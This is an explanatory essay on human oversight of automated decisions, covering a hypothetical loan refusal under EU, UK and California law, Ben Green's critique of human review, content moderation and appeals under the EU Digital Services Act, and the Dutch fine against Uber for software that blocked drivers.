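Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. A credit agency has put a stranger's unpaid debt on her file, so its software gives her a low score. The lender's software rejects her application within seconds, and no employee sees it.

| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | The lender needs an exception, such as contract or consent | The lender needs an ordinary lawful basis | The lender must give notice and offer an opt-out or a human appeal |
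| After the refusal | She can ask for human intervention and contest the decision | The lender must tell her about the decision, and she can ask for human intervention and contest it | She can ask how the software was used, and appeal if the lender offers appeals |
| If an underwriter really makes the decision | Article 22 does not cover the lender's decision, but may cover a score on which it draws strongly | The safeguards do not apply | The rules on automated decisions do not apply |

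In the EU, the lender would probably argue that it needs software to offer instant loans. She could reply that automatic refusal is not necessary, because the software could approve loans instantly and send possible refusals to a person. The Commission's proposal would have weakened her reply. Under the SCHUFA ruling, she can also pursue the credit agency, which is better able to remove the stranger's debt.

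An EU consumer credit directive that applies from 20 November 2026 also requires member states to let consumers ask for a human review when a credit assessment involves automated processing. An underwriter's participation doesn't remove this right, though it can remove the right under Article 22 of the GDPR.

In the UK, the lender doesn't have to show that automation is necessary. The woman gets similar help once she objects, so the result may be the same if she knows her rights and uses them. If she gives up and applies elsewhere, the wrong debt stays on her file.

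The new rules in the California column may not help her at all, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. That includes much of what people put in applications for personal loans. If the rules don't help, she would depend mainly on the federal duty, described earlier, to give accurate reasons for refusing credit. If the notice mentioned an unpaid debt, she would at least know what to dispute.

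Human review corrects the mistake only if the reviewer investigates the debt. Comparing the name and address on the debt with the applicant's will reveal the error in a few minutes, but a reviewer who only confirms that the score is below the lender's threshold will refuse her again.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green doubts that reviewers can usually do what these laws require. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" involvement.

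Green argues that rules on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision in those, and that the rules encourage agencies to add a person who approves everything. He thinks giving people discretion is no better, because they often misjudge which recommendations to override. He cites London police officers who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

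He finds "meaningful" oversight more promising in theory, but none of the policies defined it. They suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Judges can already disagree, but many of their overrides make matters worse. Explanations can make people trust a wrong answer. People also tend to give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often without noticing.

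Green also objects that oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it has to be good enough for that purpose.

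Human oversight can also shift blame from those who build or buy a system to those who use it. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

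### Proving that oversight works

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, no matter how accurate the algorithms became. For the rest, an agency would ask how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

Green would rely mainly on the algorithm if a decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone. He would do the same in mixed cases until research shows that the algorithm helps people decide. Green therefore accepts automation as the starting point for some decisions, despite his criticism of oversight.

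Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination. It could begin with quick online experiments on members of the public, then test the staff who would use the system, and keep monitoring them after launch. It would publish its case for using the system and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green models the proposal on a law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

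One could reply that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers. Allegheny's staff caught many faulty scores, as he acknowledges, and some suppliers in the credit experiment had information that the model lacked. But these successes depended on reviewers having useful information of their own, so they support testing each system more than a general faith in oversight.

A more serious problem is that Green asks for more evidence about algorithms than about people. An agency that must keep human decisions while it tests an algorithm may be keeping the worse option. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, for example, did worse than the algorithm. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its existing process. An agency could also run the same tests on its unaided staff to see whether waiting is safer.

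Early tests can also mislead. The effect of Kentucky's bail recommendations faded over several years, which a short experiment could not have shown. Public approval is also an imperfect guide, since a majority may support a system that mostly harms a minority.

Human review shows respect even when it doesn't improve accuracy, and that is a good reason to offer it. But it doesn't justify telling people that the review will protect them from the algorithm's mistakes, unless someone has checked that it does.

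Since 2022, the law has moved partly toward Green's position. California has defined who counts as a real reviewer, and Colorado's rules cover systems that only influence a decision. But neither state requires a business to prove that its reviewers catch errors before it starts using a system.

### What reviewers need

The EDPS shares many of Green's doubts, but its 2025 paper focuses on improving oversight. California's tests resemble the one the EDPS borrows from Sterz and colleagues, but leave out the reviewer's intentions.

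Intentions matter because staff often put their employer first. The EDPS describes a 2025 study by the European Commission's research centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness. A reviewer could pass all three of California's tests and still do the same.

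The EDPS suggests having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's, when time allows. In important cases, two people could review the file separately, so that neither influences the other. The EDPS also recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, because research has found that this can reduce automation bias.

Regulators still need a way to tell whether reviewers are paying attention. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. In Spain, auditors found that police followed a domestic violence risk tool 95 percent of the time. That figure, like any agreement or override rate, does not show whether the police were right to follow the tool.

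Suppose a lender's software is right in 98 percent of cases. A perfect reviewer would change an average of two decisions in every 100, and in about 13 percent of batches of 100 she would change none. Her record for such a batch would be the same as that of someone who approved everything without reading it.

An organisation can tell such people apart by planting errors, as the EDPS recommends. Airport software already inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times, then immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A lender could similarly add invented applications with known errors to its reviewers' files.

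## Content removal and account suspension on online platforms

Mainly because of the volume of decisions, online platforms often let software remove a post or suspend an account, and involve a person only if the user objects. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million moderation decisions, about 3.4 million a day, that the EU's eight largest social media platforms reported between July and December 2025. Spending one minute on each would take more than 7,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day, not counting the time needed to review posts that stayed up.

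Waiting for a person also has a cost, because a harmful video can reach most of its audience before a reviewer opens it.

### Removal, review or no action

A platform's software typically estimates each post's chance of breaking a rule. It removes posts that score above an upper threshold set by the platform, ignores those below a lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. As in Chow's rule, the best thresholds depend on the harm each kind of error does and the effort review takes, so a platform can sensibly remove suspected terrorist recruitment at a lower score than a suspected insult.

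The made-up figures below describe one day on a platform with 1 million new posts, of which 10,000 are harmful. Reviewers get every post that scores at least 10 percent but below the removal threshold.

| Removal threshold | Removed automatically | Harmless posts among those removed | Sent to reviewers | Harmful posts among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,100 | 100 | 8,700 | 4,500 |
| 80% | 7,300 | 400 | 6,500 | 2,600 |
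| 50% | 9,800 | 1,300 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Another 500 harmful posts score below 10 percent and stay up unless a user reports them.

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 percent immediately removes 1,900 more harmful posts, along with 300 harmless ones. Lowering it again to 50 percent removes another 1,600 harmful posts but also 900 harmless ones, a much worse ratio. The platform may have to accept this anyway if reviewers can read only 5,000 posts a day, because the queue would grow at either of the higher thresholds.

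In spring 2020, COVID-19 kept many of YouTube's reviewers away from work, so the company let software remove more videos without a human check. It removed 11.4 million videos in three months, a record at the time. It reversed 50 percent of the removals that were appealed, up from 25 percent.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took the opposite approach in January 2025. It estimated that one or two of every 10 removals might be mistakes, and said it would require much higher confidence before its software took a post down. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Meanwhile, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from six or seven of every 10,000 views to about nine. Meta attributed the increase partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes,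 so the figures do not isolate the effect of the higher confidence requirement.

### The right to a second decision

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) generally lets platforms automate the initial decision, but gives users several ways to challenge it. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the statement must be specific and cite the law or term of service behind the decision. The platform must also disclose in the statement whether it used automation.

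The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not fully automate its decisions on complaints, and qualified staff must supervise them. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain, so the procedure can correct false negatives as well as false positives.

Before suspending someone for frequently posting clearly illegal content, the platform must give a warning and consider the individual case. For most other decisions, the Act requires human review only after the decision is made, and only if the user asks for it.

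Having a person review complaints could satisfy the ban on solely automated complaint decisions even if the reviewer receives no new information. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, partly because users did not seem able to add explanations or evidence to their appeals (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). A reviewer who sees only the post may not realise that a violent image came from a news report or that an apparent insult was a joke between friends.

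Users can also go to a certified dispute body outside the platform. These bodies must be independent and charge users little or nothing, as Hughes (2026) explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe. The bodies can review removals, account suspensions, lost advertising income and decisions to leave a reported post up, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but do not have to follow the rulings.

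### How often platforms change their minds

Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in the two years to February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Users who complain about a platform's decision often succeed. In the second half of 2024, users challenged more than 16 million removals by Meta and TikTok and won almost 35 percent of the time, according to a document published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decisions at least in part in 17.7 million cases, or 39.1 percent.

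The two rates cover different platforms, so comparing them does not show that moderation got worse. They also cannot measure how many decisions were wrong overall, for the same reason that health insurers' reversal rates cannot. Maynard adds that the platforms report these figures themselves and that TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the total.

Far fewer disputes go to bodies outside the platform. The Commission says that these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed. Some reversals are not based on the post itself, because Appeals Centre Europe, for instance, can rule for the user by default when a platform does not hand over the disputed content.

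### Why the database is hard to compare

Platforms must also send an anonymised copy of each statement of reasons to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, the database reported 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days and classed 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

That percentage is a poor guide to social media. A few marketplaces dominate the total, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings in a month, according to Maynard's separate analysis of the database. If one large marketplace changed how it labelled its delistings, the percentage could move sharply even if platforms treated people's posts exactly as before.

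The label also does not show what any human reviewer did. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a study of what decision records need to contain, notes that the database records automated detection separately from automated decisions. If software flags a post and an employee approves its removal, the platform can report automated detection and a human decision, and the entry would be the same whether the employee spent two seconds or 10 minutes on the post.

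Platforms have sometimes reported their use of automation inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research finding that X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed extensive use of solely automated moderation in their periodic reports but did not class the corresponding actions as fully automated in the database.

Reasons for removal are hard to compare too. The most common one in the database is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' own rules and found that many rules could plausibly fit several categories. Poorly designed categories may therefore explain part of the heavy use of "other", although the study's automated classifications agreed only modestly with those of its single human annotator.

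To fix some of this, the EU has required platforms since July 2025 to use a common template for their periodic reports, with the same content categories as the database. The European Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) that this makes it possible to check the reports and the database against each other.

Trujillo and colleagues did so for the eight social media platforms and found problems at all of them. X submitted almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days of the period, and half of its decisions took more than a month to appear there. YouTube's usually took one day. User numbers are also uncertain, since YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Dividing complaints by that figure would make YouTube's Dutch complaint rate look too low.

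Reported error rates also depend on how a platform counts errors. If two platforms each remove 1,000 posts automatically, 80 of them wrongly, one that counts only the 20 successful complaints will report an error rate of 2 percent. One that has staff recheck a random sample will report about 8 percent, four times as high, because its method detects errors that complaints miss.

### What a yearly audit can establish

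The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion on the platform's compliance with its duties, including complaint handling, can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, with a report on how it is responding to the recommendations.

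A positive audit opinion on complaint handling does not mean that the platform decides complaints correctly. An auditor can confirm that users have a working complaint form and that trained staff supervise the replies, yet not know how many rejected complaints should have succeeded.

Finding that out would take a random sample, as with insurers' denials, and the sample should include both removals and posts left up. The auditor should also report the results by language.

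### Languages and dialects

In 2025, Manuel Tonneau and colleagues tested hate-speech detection on a random sample of posts from one day on Twitter, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The publicly available models performed far worse on these posts than on the datasets researchers normally use, especially in non-European languages. They often confused hate speech with merely offensive language. The researchers concluded that platforms could catch a large share of hate speech with such models only if people did much of the checking.

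Platforms' private models may be better, but there is some evidence of unequal errors in practice. A 2022 review by the consultancy BSR, commissioned by Meta, examined the company's moderation during the 2021 violence in Israel and Gaza. It found that Meta wrongly removed Arabic posts more often than Hebrew ones, and left harmful posts up more often when they were in Hebrew. This was partly because Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

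Error rates can also differ between dialects of the same language. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The people who labelled the training data had made the same mistake, so a reviewer unfamiliar with the dialect might well uphold the software's decision.

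Very large platforms must report the accuracy of their automated moderation separately for each official EU language. This helps speakers of Maltese or Estonian, but the requirement does not cover Arabic or Turkish, which are not official EU languages, and a single figure for English does not reveal errors in a particular dialect.

### The Uber drivers whom software suspended

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a €824,990,000 fine against Uber for letting software block drivers' accounts. The case covers 2018 to 2022 and falls under the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions with serious effects, not the DSA.

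Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also blocked drivers with low ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low, according to the AP. "There was no human assessment here," the AP said in a statement quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026).

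A person could have looked for facts missing from the data. A detour might be due to a closed road, which the driver could prove with a photograph. Ratings can also be misleading, particularly for new drivers. Two one-star ratings among a driver's first 10 bring an otherwise perfect average down to 4.2, while the same two among 500 leave it at 4.98. A person reading the comments might find that both customers were complaining about the traffic.

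The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020. The CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, the AP, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and that Uber has since stopped both violations.

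Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently removed drivers for suspected fraud without human review, and that it had never automated permanent removals, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension.

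Even if Uber is right about permanent removals, that would not rebut the finding on temporary blocks. Reviewing a decision after a driver complains also does not address the AP's main objection. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

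Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it removed 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for removal, and excludes drivers the software temporarily blocked for suspected fraud. The AP has not published the total number of drivers affected. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The fine is about 1.85 percent of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 percent.

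Uber has appealed, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) still described the case as under appeal in early November 2026. Uber is also contesting the AP's fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024, which arose from the same French drivers' complaint. A Swiss digital rights group that helped the drivers is preparing a class action seeking compensation for them.

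### A lost post and a lost income

A driver who normally clears €120 a day loses €840 if wrongly blocked for a week, may still have to make car payments, and does not get the money back when the account reopens. By contrast, a wrongly removed holiday photograph loses little of its value if the platform restores it a week later.

Suspending drivers first can be wrong even when most fraud flags are correct, because of what honest drivers lose. Suppose 70 percent of flags are correct, a suspended honest driver loses €120 a day, and a dishonest driver who keeps working costs the platform and its customers €40 a day. Suspending every flagged driver costs honest drivers an average of €36 per flag per day (30 percent of €120), while letting all of them work costs the platform and its customers €28 (70 percent of €40). At these costs, suspending first does less harm only if more than 75 percent of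 flags are correct.

The answer depends on what the driver is suspected of. If a passenger reports an assault, leaving the driver on the road could do far more harm than a loss of €40 a day, so the platform should block the account and have someone investigate within hours. For a suspicious detour, it could hold back the disputed part of the fare and let the driver keep working until a person has reviewed the case.

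Removing first and reviewing later is easier to justify for posts, because a harmful one can spread within hours and most people don't earn a living from what they publish. But a video maker or an online shop can lose income just as a driver does, and restoring a political post the day after an election is of little use to its author.

Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required very large platforms to give the media companies it covers 24 hours to reply before restricting their content under the platforms' own terms, according to an answer published by the European Parliament. The Act does not require such notice for freelance drivers or small online shops.
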